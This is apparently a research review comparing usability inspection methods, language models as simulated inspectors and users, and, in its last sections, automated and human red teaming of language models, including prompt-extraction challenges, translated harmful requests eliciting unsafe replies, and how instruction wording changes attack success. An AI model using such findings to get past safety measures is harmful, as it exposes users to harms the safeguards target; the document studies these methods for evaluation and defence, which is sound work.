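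Students who scanned eliminated fewer suspected problems and raised more false alarms. Those who searched systematically did almost as well as those who started from a user's goal or task. Relying on the same knowledge to find suspected problems and to judge them also seemed to cause mistakes. One group, looking for the price of a student ticket, suspected that users might not recognise some buttons as links. They confirmed the problem even though they had noted reaching the list of prices.

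The evidence for this model comes mainly from its authors' own studies, and partly from what students wrote about their reasoning. Validity was 50% in the first inspection of the transport site, up from 31% for the drawing editor. Cockton and colleagues think the longer report form helped by making analysts consider whether to eliminate a problem. But the studies also used different products, and problems on a transport website may be easier to judge.

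### Why the same flaw can be harmless or serious

Two of the predictions about the drawing editor concerned its status bar, the strip that displays messages about what the program is doing. One was that the bar gave misleading information while people worked with text, and the other was that it was so badly positioned that users would miss much of what it displayed. The more accurate the second prediction was, the less the first one mattered, because, as Cockton and Woolrych point out, misleading messages have no effect on users who never read them. An inspector studying the screen is likely to read the bar and notice the error, but may overestimate its consequences, since someone busy with a drawing may never look at the bar.

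Skilled or highly motivated users may overcome a flaw that would stop others, and unskilled users may have no trouble with a system that demands little of them.

Inspectors can miss a problem when each step looks harmless but the sequence causes trouble. Huq, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Automated Intervention and Actual User Experience*, describe a case from tests of Money Manager, an Android app, with five blind people. To record an expense, a user fills in a form and presses a button. This fails unless the user has already set up a spending category and an income, but the app does not make this clear. Almost all the participants had to redo the process after it failed, and three could not complete the task. One of them said, "I don't know what I'm doing wrong here." An inspector who looked only at the form might notice the empty category menu but not recognize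 it as a problem.

Cockton and Woolrych argue that inspection methods very rarely lead analysts to consider how the user, the task and the system will combine. The methods also do not take analysts through all the possibilities, so analysts choose sample tasks or features more or less at random.

### What a checklist contributes

Heuristics did little to help the drawing editor's analysts with either step. The analysts cited ill-fitting heuristics for 69% of their predictions. When they cited a suitable heuristic and the prediction was correct, the problem tended to be minor or rare. Cockton and Woolrych suggest that the serious problems may have been obvious without a heuristic.

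The Hewlett-Packard experiment provides similar evidence about a longer list of guidelines. Its evaluators noted how they found each problem. *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes* says that those using guidelines reported finding 34% of their problems through earlier experience with the system and another 23% as a side effect, such as noticing a badly organised menu while checking a rule about screen layout. Fewer than half of the problems therefore came from applying the guidelines as intended.

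So naming a rule that the design breaks does not make an inspector's prediction more trustworthy. A list of design faults also gives inspectors little help in recognising when a fault does not matter, so a longer list would not necessarily reduce false alarms. The choice of rule can still affect what developers do. In the hotel system, if the inspector blames the misleading message on poor error wording, the developers may reword it. If the inspector blames a failure to prevent errors, the developers may stop the grid from accepting nights that are already taken, so that nobody sees the message.

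### Accessibility guidelines and disabled users

Heuristics may fail only because they are vague. We can check this by looking at web accessibility, the practice of making websites usable by disabled people, because its guidelines are more precise. The best known are the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium. Version 2.0, published in 2008, includes criteria that developers can test, and a site can conform at level A, AA or AAA (the strictest).

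*Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) tested 16 websites with 32 blind people. Ten people used each site, thinking aloud as they did typical tasks, and the tests found 1,383 instances of problems. WCAG 2.0 criteria directly addressed 50.4% of these, so an inspector who applied every criterion perfectly and noticed nothing else would still miss about half.

The two largest categories with no coverage, which made up 13.5% of all problems, concerned where information was. Users failed to find information on the page where they expected it 88 times. For example, a museum's page about an object did not say which room the object was in. Users found information somewhere unexpected 99 times. A general rule cannot specify what visitors will expect on a particular page, so an inspector would have to know something about the visitors.

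Some specialists would classify these as usability problems and leave them out of accessibility guidelines, and the guidelines' coverage would look better if researchers did not count them. Power and colleagues disagree, because accessibility is supposed to ensure that disabled people can use the web. They also cite earlier research in which blind people and other users had some of the same problems, and the blind people rated those problems as more severe.

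Meeting a criterion did not always solve the problem it addressed. On 117 occasions, participants had trouble telling where a link led, and in 41 of these cases the site had correctly implemented the relevant criterion. Participants still ran into problems 51 times on the only site that conformed at level AAA, and they rated 18 of these instances as major or catastrophic. The researchers had checked only each site's home page for conformance, so some of these problems may have been on pages with violations.

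The guidelines still had some predictive value. Sites that violated more WCAG 2.0 criteria tended to cause each user more problems, with a correlation of 0.54 once the researchers excluded one extreme site. Sites that conformed at level A did not have significantly fewer problems than sites that failed, but with so few sites the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Other comparisons also found large gaps. Rømen and Svanæs (2012), in *Validating WCAG versions 1.0 and 2.0 through usability testing with disabled users*, observed seven disabled people and a control group of six using two websites. Power and colleagues also cite an investigation by Britain's Disability Rights Commission in which disabled people attempted 913 tasks on 100 sites. For the newer WCAG 2.1, *TaskAudit* (2025) cites a study by Mateus and others that counted types of problem instead of instances.

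| Comparison | WCAG version | Share of users' problems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Disability Rights Commission | 1.0 | 55% |
| Rømen and Svanæs | 1.0 | 27% |
| Rømen and Svanæs | 2.0 | 32% |
| Power and colleagues | 1.0 | 43% |
| Power and colleagues | 2.0 | 50% |
| Mateus and others | 2.1 | 61% (22 of 36 types) |

The range is wide, partly because the studies involved different sites and users. Rømen and Svanæs had only seven disabled participants, so their figures were imprecise, and allowing for this raised them to 42% and 49%. In the two studies that compared WCAG versions on the same problems, WCAG 2.0 appeared to improve coverage by only five to seven percentage points.

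Inspectors often misapply the guidelines, which these percentages do not take into account. Power and colleagues cite an experiment by Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper in which experts using WCAG 2.0 missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false. If experts missed 32% of the problems that WCAG covers, they would find only about a third of the problems blind users encountered. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies that may have defined true problems differently.

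Precise rules also flag features that cause little harm. Huq and colleagues ran 20 sessions with 13 blind people on four Android apps. The tasks led participants through known faults, a few of which the researchers had planted. Missing button labels are among the faults that automated tools check for most often. Participants encountered them 35 times and were unbothered nine times, in some cases because they had already met a similar screen or because the phone recognised the icon and announced a plus sign. But in a dictionary app, where all five tabs for the main features lacked labels, every participant constantly needed hints. The same rule violation could be trivial or serious, depending on what other information the user had.

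Automated tools apply rules without human judgement. Mateus, Silva and colleagues compared two of these tools with the experience of visually impaired users in *Accessibility of Mobile Applications*. According to Huq and colleagues, the tools detected three of the 39 types of problem that users reported, and flagged 11 types that no user mentioned. Counted by type, their thoroughness was 0.08 (3 of 39) and their validity 0.21 (3 of 14), although more users might have confirmed some of the 11.

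Adding people with relevant knowledge seems to help. In *Accessibility of Mobile Apps for Visually Impaired Users*, Mateus, Souza and Freire (2023) had 17 software developers and ten specialists in human-computer interaction with accessibility experience inspect two apps that visually impaired people had already tested. The specialists found more types of problems than the developers did. This fits Cockton and Woolrych's explanation, though the wider range of reports could also include more false alarms.

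### What makes a problem hard to find

Inspectors tend to miss problems that take effort to reach. Cockton and colleagues found that analysts of the drawing editor rarely discovered problems that required more than trivial inspection, a highly significant result. An inspector can see at a glance that toolbar buttons are small, but has to group some objects, ungroup them and try to carry on to learn that ungrouping requires a second, unprompted action. Some analysts still predicted the ungrouping problem.

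Other problems come from combining parts that seem acceptable on their own. In AnkiDroid, a flashcard app that Huq and colleagues tested, the text fields for a new card had labels and hints. Participants still considered them badly labelled because of the unlabelled or mislabelled buttons around them. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) describes a correctly labelled dialog box that opens without receiving keyboard focus, so a blind user may be unable to reach it. An inspector who checked only the label would miss the problem.

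It is also hard to notice what is missing. AnkiDroid didn't announce when a participant saved a card, and participants realised it had worked only when they went back through the page and found the fields empty. Huq and colleagues had reviewed 31 papers on automated ways to find or fix accessibility faults in mobile apps, and sorted the faults into 22 types. None covered missing feedback or instructions, yet participants ran into such problems 37 times. The Builder analysts had similar trouble with functions missing from both the specification and the program.

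Inspectors may also overlook a problem because they know something that users do not. After a participant revealed the answer on a flashcard, AnkiDroid showed buttons labelled "3d" and "1m", among others, meaning that the card would return in three days or one minute. A check for missing labels would pass these buttons, and someone who already knew how the app schedules cards could easily work out the abbreviations. The abbreviations meant nothing to the participants, and two of the five needed a hint to continue.

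## How models compare with people as inspectors and as users

In a usability comparison, a language model can inspect a design as an expert would or attempt a task as a user would. So far, researchers have mostly checked model inspectors against other inspectors. They have checked simulated users more directly, by giving real people the same tasks.

### Models as inspectors

In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 20 screenshots of P3M, a Brazilian website with maps and graphs about mining, and asked it to apply Nielsen's later list of ten heuristics. Three experts had already found 66 problems on the site. GPT-4o made 111 reports and matched 14 of the experts' 66 problems, or 21%.

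The researchers judged 27 of GPT-4o's 111 reports (24.3%) to be false. But 43 reports were duplicates, and 40% of the 68 distinct ones were false. Nine of the false reports were about things a still image cannot show, such as whether the site responds to a click. It did when the researchers tried the working site. Some of the 14 matches also look generous. One pairs GPT-4o's complaint about a dense, disorganised side menu with an expert's remark that the filters by region made no sense.

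In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) got a much better result from GPT-4 on two mobile apps, one for renting a home and one for learning languages. GPT-4 found 73% and 77% of the problems, while five freelance experts together found 57% and 63%. However, the researchers compiled the list of problems from the reports of GPT-4, the experts and five research assistants, then removed those they did not consider real. GPT-4 was therefore scored against a list that included its own reports that passed this check.

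The check removed 95 reports by GPT-4 and nine by the experts. For the two apps combined, the scores are:

| | Thoroughness | Validity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 184/246 = 0.75 | 184/279 = 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Five experts together | 147/246 = 0.60 | 147/156 = 0.94 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 found more problems, but the experts performed better when false alarms are counted. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it required GPT-4 to identify at least two problems for each heuristic. The sample instructions for the experts had no such minimum.

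GPT-4 also made mistakes that the experts did not, such as criticising the phone's own Wi-Fi icon as part of the app. It found only six of the 13 problems that involved more than one screen, while the experts found 11. One of these problems was a lesson that was labelled a "session" or a "course" on later screens. However, the experts reported fewer problems as they worked through the tasks, and GPT-4 showed no such decline.

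Repeated runs of one model agree with each other much more than human evaluators usually do. Over three months, GPT-4 kept finding about 94% of what it had reported in the first run. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025) had GPT-4o read the source code of 30 websites three times each and decide whether each site violated each heuristic. Two runs gave the same answer 84% of the time. But GPT-4o found a violation in more than four-fifths of cases, and two runs that answered at random in that proportion would agree about 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.50. The runs gave the same severity rating only 56% of the time.

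Platt and colleagues point out that a consistent model may be consistently wrong. Running such a model a second time is also less useful than adding a second human evaluator, because the second run will miss most of the problems that the first run missed.

These three studies compared models with experts, with a pooled list and with other runs of the same model, so none shows how well a model predicts the problems real users have. All three used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Maiorano (2026), in *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*, came somewhat closer to users by comparing simulated complaints with app reviews and support tweets, but the overlap was low and the estimates were unstable. *UXBench* (2026) scores model inspectors by whether another program can use their reports to measurably improve the interface. This resembles John and Marks's check on design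 changes, but without new user tests.

### Models that know too much

In a cognitive walkthrough, the inspector has to imagine what a newcomer would not know or remember. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) compared a model's walkthroughs with people's. The model performed more consistently when it had a record of every screen it had visited and every action it had taken. People have no such record and sometimes forget what they have seen, so a model with one is bad at revealing where a learner would get lost, even though it is good at completing the task.

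*What Would GPT Click* (2026) used models to simulate 12 real first-click studies, in which participants see a screen and a task and researchers record where they click first. The models produced misleading clicks and explanations because they associated words differently from people. This is a serious fault in a simulated newcomer, which should pick the label that seems closest to its goal. Giving the models personas or changing their settings had only superficial effects.

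### How tau-bench works

The most detailed comparisons of simulated and human users are based on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The tasks test an agent, a language model that can look up and change database records and has a list of company policies to follow.

Another model usually plays the customer, following a short description of what the customer wants. In one task, the customer wants to swap a desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available, get the difference on a gift card, and know the total they will get back. The agent and the customer exchange messages until the customer is finished. The agent passes only if a program confirms that the database is in the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contained the required information.

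In early 2026, two teams replaced the simulated customer with a person and left everything else unchanged. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues) used the shop tasks, with participants from four countries. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues) covered both sets of tasks, with participants from the United States.

### Scores that depend on the simulator

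Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the model playing the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, had a success rate on the shop tasks that ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success rates for the same simulator varied by about three points between runs, so chance probably does not explain the whole difference. The researchers could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was better at playing the customer or had seen the tasks during training. Either way, two companies could test the same agent with different simulators and report scores about nine points apart.

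They then compared simulated customers with people on 18 of the tasks. They chose these by running each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then taking three tasks at each success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Most of the groups they studied had about 40 people, who each attempted four tasks.

The researchers measured the difference with calibration error. At each level, they took the gap between the agent's success rate with people and its success rate with simulated users, ignoring which was higher. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more human attempts:

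Calibration error = Σ (share of human attempts at the level × |success with people − success with simulated users|)

A simulator that matched people at every level would score 0. Among American participants, two levels stood out:

| Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
| 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |

If both levels have equal weight, the calibration error for the two is 25.9 points. Comparing average success rates would hide most of this error, since the averages, 30% and 34.9%, differ by only 4.9 points. Across all six levels, the calibration error was 15.1 points.

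The simulation therefore underrated the agent on the hardest tasks and overrated it on moderately difficult ones. The first result is partly built into the method. A task counted as hardest if the agent had failed it five times out of five, so the success rate with people could only be the same or higher. Some tasks probably counted as hardest through bad luck, since an agent that normally completes a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row. The overrating of moderate tasks has no such cause, but it is based on only three tasks.

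When the researchers prompted the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 changed difficulty level. They attribute this to the prompt, but with only five runs per task, some of the changes are probably due to chance.

### One simulator, different groups of people

The American participants were White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary.

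| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, even after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, though this group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Because the researchers grouped people by race and by how they described their speech, the study cannot show which features of the users' messages caused the failures.

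The researchers compared all of these groups with the same simulated results, which averaged 50% because of how they chose the tasks. That average is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but 10.6 points too high for AAVE speakers, and this gap accounts for about half of the calibration error for AAVE speakers. A developer who looked only at the simulated score would not know that the agent served AAVE speakers worse.

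Describing the customer's background to the simulator did not reliably help. Seshadri and colleagues gave it typical names and a home city for each of the three countries outside the United States. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. These changes may be partly due to chance, since the researchers recalculated the difficulty levels each time.

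Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the failures with people, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2% respectively. A team that studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's execution and neglect how it handles customers who misunderstand it or leave something out. This comparison is the closest the study comes to counting misses, but it covers types of failure and does not match individual problems, so it gives no thoroughness or validity score.

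### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three different people did each of the 165 tasks. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators and scored each simulator's similarity to people from 0 to 100. The overall score is the average of six measures: communication style, how the customer gives information, seeks clarification, reacts to errors, and rates the agent afterwards, and 100 minus the calibration error.

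For the four measures of behaviour, the researchers counted features of the messages and compared the rates. A feature's score is twice the lower rate divided by the sum of the two rates, multiplied by 100, so equal rates would score 100. For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, so the score is 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) × 100, or about 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. When the researchers compared groups of people with one another, the score was 92.7. No simulator was best at more than one of the six measures:

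| Measure | People compared with people | Best simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 60.8 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 88.9 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Seeking clarification | 88.0 | 83.1 (GPT-5-mini) |
| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 88.1 (GPT-5.1) |
| Rating the agent | 97.4 | 78.3 (Claude 3 Haiku) |
| Calibration error, in points (lower is better) | 8.1 | 8.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

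The simulators were generally too cooperative and too uniform. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and a postcode, and later wrote "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered the same questions in polite, complete sentences and finished in three turns. People also complained more sharply when something went wrong, while simulators tended to suggest another approach.

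Cooperative customers made the agent look better. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The success rate was lower than with people for four models that other researchers had trained to simulate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the models' trouble following the task descriptions, not to greater realism.

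The simulator with the highest overall score may not be the most useful. The score includes communication style, such as how often a customer uses dashes, which has little to do with whether an agent can help them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, yet its calibration error was as low as that between groups of people. A simulator may therefore predict how often an agent succeeds without writing like a person. But with 31 simulators, one could match people by chance, so the result would need to be repeated with new tasks and participants.

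Two groups of people will not have identical success rates, so even a very good simulator would have some calibration error. The error of 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English is not far above the 8.1-point difference between groups of people, but the error of 20.3 for AAVE speakers is well above it. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different agents, tasks and difficulty levels.

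### What the success rates leave out

After each conversation, the participants rated the agent in a survey. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. On a three-step scale of how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 steps higher than people's. GPT-5.1 also rated it more likely that customers would want to use the agent again, but slightly less likely that the agent had completed the task.

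People also disagreed with tau-bench's automatic check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. They may have been wrong in some cases, since a customer can leave satisfied without noticing that the agent recorded something incorrectly. But the check accepts only one final database state, and a customer's problem may have other reasonable solutions.

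Neither kind of success measures harm. An agent that insulted a customer or revealed someone else's address would still pass the automatic check if it completed the return correctly. The results show that simulated users can misrepresent an agent's competence, but not how many harmful replies a simulation would miss.

The participants in both studies were also paid to play a role. None of them missed a flight or lost a refund if the agent failed, so real customers may be less patient, and the true gap between simulators and customers may be larger than the one measured. Zhou and colleagues probably narrowed the measured gap further by using GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and keep only those in which the participant had played the role well. This removed careless work, but some real customers are careless too. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 also rejected six of the 40 that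 a researcher had found acceptable.

Role-playing can also widen the gap. In one shop task, the customer's card did not have enough credit for an order. The participant had to ask about splitting the payment, then about cancelling the most expensive item, then about switching to cheaper versions, and finally about cancelling the whole order. Someone reading these requests from a sheet could easily skip one, which would count as a user error. A real customer would be less likely to forget what they wanted.

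Each team also tested people with only one agent, so the studies cannot show whether simulators rank agents in the same order as people would. That is often what a developer wants to know. A simulator that overrated every agent by ten points could still identify the best one.

### Simulating trust in an answer

Trusting a wrong answer can also harm a user. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to replicate Rel-A.I., an earlier experiment on trust, with models in place of people. In the original, 50 participants saw questions from five subjects, including law and college mathematics. With each question they saw the beginning of an AI system's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

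On average, people relied on the answer about 87% of the time when the wording was confident and 9% when it was doubtful. Mistral Small, which had the smallest error of the four models in the main test, relied on it about 43% of the time when the wording was confident and 11% when it was doubtful. Its rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Someone using it to test a chatbot would seriously underestimate how often people accept confidently worded mistakes.

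Wang and Hu also checked whether the models reproduced differences in how often people relied on answers about different topics. For example, people relied on answers about mathematics seven to nine points more often than answers about law. Mistral Small's average error for such differences was 8.3 points, which is worse than the 4.6-point error from assuming that the topic makes no difference. A new study with 50 people would have an expected error of 3.5 points, assuming that each decision was independent.

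Several models still ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording in roughly the right order, mostly because they, like people, trusted confident wording more. Adding personas again had mixed results. In one small model, personas reduced the error in overall rates from 37.8 points to 20.0 but increased the error in differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

The experiment provides little evidence about the best current models. Wang and Hu tested only open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, not the leading commercial systems. The original researchers had not released individual participants' choices or the exact pairing of questions and wording, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairing.

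### Do stronger models make better users?

More capable models are not reliably better at imitating users. In the tau-bench comparison, OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the 74.7 of the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, ten points below Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model.

One likely reason is that developers train assistants to be clear, polite and helpful, and customers are often none of these. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reviews evidence that this training makes models less varied and too likely to agree. It favours simulating users with base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

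Prompts have not solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

*AutoSim* (2026) found a similar limit with simulated users of a conversational search system. The simulator's messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its searches almost never retrieved the same passages as real users' searches. Even when the prompt included real users' messages as examples, a classifier could easily distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. Changing the model's weights closed this gap, which prompting had failed to do, and removed a bias in the evaluation.

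Other researchers have also had more success with training. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model that was rewarded when a judge mistook its reply for the real user's. Training made it better at passing for the user, while GPT-5 and another much larger model did little better than the small model had before training. *MIMESIS* (2026) compared two small trained simulators with newer commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. Even the smaller, four-billion-parameter simulator matched human conversations more closely than the commercial models did on features such as style, technical skill and pacing. Simulators that sound more like users should make a test more realistic, but these comparisons do not show that they would expose the same problems as users.

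Simulated users may help developers improve an agent even if they give a poor estimate of how well it will perform. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments, reports that the UserRL project used simulated users to train a mid-sized open model that then outperformed commercial models. Tests with real people confirmed the improvement.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. This lets developers check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold with people, without paying participants to repeat every conversation.

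## What model-generated red teaming covers

A model-written attack doesn't have to resemble ordinary use, whereas a simulated customer is a poor test if it behaves unlike real customers. The attack is meant to make the system misbehave, and one determined person is enough to cause some harms. The coverage of model-written attacks depends mainly on which harms, people and situations the testers told the models to consider.

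### Decisions made before the first probe

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, says the practice mainly aims for a complete view of a system's "harm surface". Testers have to decide what belongs to that surface. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), designing a campaign includes deciding its scope and who will do the testing. These decisions can draw on a threat model that considers the system's expected uses and areas that have caused trouble before.

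If the hotel's list of harms covers false cancellation terms, invented refunds and insults, the attacker model could generate a million messages on those subjects and none about whether a guest who uses a wheelchair can reach the room.

Most red-teaming papers reuse an existing classification of risks. Of the 76 papers reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), 53 did so and only four proposed their own. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. If a popular classification omits a harm, many tests will omit it too, and comparing those tests with one another will not reveal the omission.

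Testers can widen the search by giving the attacker model personas. *AutoRed* (2025) uses roles such as engineer and pharmacist. Its prompts differed more from their starting prompts, and from one another, than the prompts in the comparison datasets did. But prompts can differ greatly in meaning and still concern only the harms on the original list.

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, some of the same researchers interviewed 22 people who make or evaluate red-teaming datasets (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that these practitioners tended to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user when thinking about risk. Some risks come from exchanges over several turns or in several languages, which a list of single English prompts cannot reproduce. For example, the hotel chatbot's offer of a third-floor room is harmful only if the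 guest has already said that stairs are a problem.

The judge also limits what the test covers. If the attacker model provokes a harm that the judge's criteria leave out, the test records a safe reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. It notes that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can change what red teaming covers.

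### Automated and human red teams on fixed tasks

Automated attacks work well when testers have already chosen the targets. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a platform with set challenges such as getting a language model to reveal protected information. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

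Users chose how to work rather than being assigned a method, and the more skilled or persistent ones may have been more likely to write scripts. Mulla and colleagues also initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who soon gave up usually counted as manual failures. More than half of the 347 "automated" cases also included manual work, and these succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast.

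*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares automated search with human experts, using equal numbers of queries. The automated search found failures in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, at 3.9 times the experts' rate, and identified 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, 21 of them severe. The paper also reports full coverage, but only of six threat categories that the researchers had chosen in advance.

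People can still be very effective attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest with $20,000 in prizes in which human participants defeated all 40 challenges.

These results concern known targets. A Crucible user gets no credit for discovering that the system could hurt someone in a way the challenge doesn't cover.

### The threat-model coverage gap

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues against treating such results as evidence that human red teamers are becoming unnecessary. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model was written for and the one that uses the released system.

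Benchmarks reflect the people who build them, so at present they are mostly based on English, American and British law, and Western institutions. A test built from a specification rarely finds harms that the specification left out. Automation cannot solve this, because noticing that a category of harm is missing usually takes familiarity with a place where it occurs.

Gaikwad supports the argument with precedents from other fields. Cryptographers spent years testing the mathematics of their systems, but a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people. Doctors later found that the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. These cases show that a sound test can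 be uninformative about people or failures it left out, but not how large that gap is in AI.

Gaikwad took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and used a program to translate them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He or she then tested the English and translated versions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The results exclude 25 copyright requests, which mainly tested whether the model could write song lyrics in each language. On the other 75, the model gave no unsafe replies in English and five to eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%).

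Chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.0013). That calculation treats the 375 replies as independent, although they answer five translations of the same 75 requests. Comparing only English (0 of 75) with Swahili (8 of 75) still gives a p-value of about 0.003.

The judge is a more serious weakness, because it was a small classifier and no native speakers checked how it labelled the replies. If it wrongly flagged 9% of safe replies in the other languages and none in English, the study would have found much the same result even if the replies were equally safe in every language. Gaikwad acknowledges that the study did not check for this.

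Even if the labels are right, they support only part of the argument. The experiment could show that English prompts miss failures in other languages, but not that the list of harms lacks a category, because all six versions used the same list. Automation can evidently search a wider area when someone defines it. Once a person had thought to add the languages, an automated process found these failures in about two hours on a laptop. Gaikwad also cites MM-ART, another automated method, which found up to 195% more failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single English prompts.

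The claim that automation cannot discover the missing area remains an assertion. Gaikwad says the claim would be false if an automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list found local harms as often as evaluators from the places concerned, but the experiment included no such evaluators. Gaikwad proposes measuring how efficiently a method searches a given threat model separately from how quickly it adds harms that nobody had listed.

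### How instructions change the results

Testers also shape a search by how they word their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined each harm in detail, while others never defined what would count as harmful. The paper identifies 13 ways the instructions differed, including in their examples, time limits and required expertise.

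They then tested some of these differences in a simulation. They started with five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red teamers. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each version and used them against each of five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

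| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in moderate detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without definitions of harm / with definitions | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The effect of specificity depended on the type of harm. Success rates fell as the instructions became more specific about physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%) and autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%). For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. One possible reason is that naming a severe physical harm makes a well-protected model more likely to refuse.

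The figures for examples and definitions are less reliable. Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove these features themselves, and each was either present or absent throughout a template. With only five templates, something else about their wording could explain the differences. Length was not assigned at random either.

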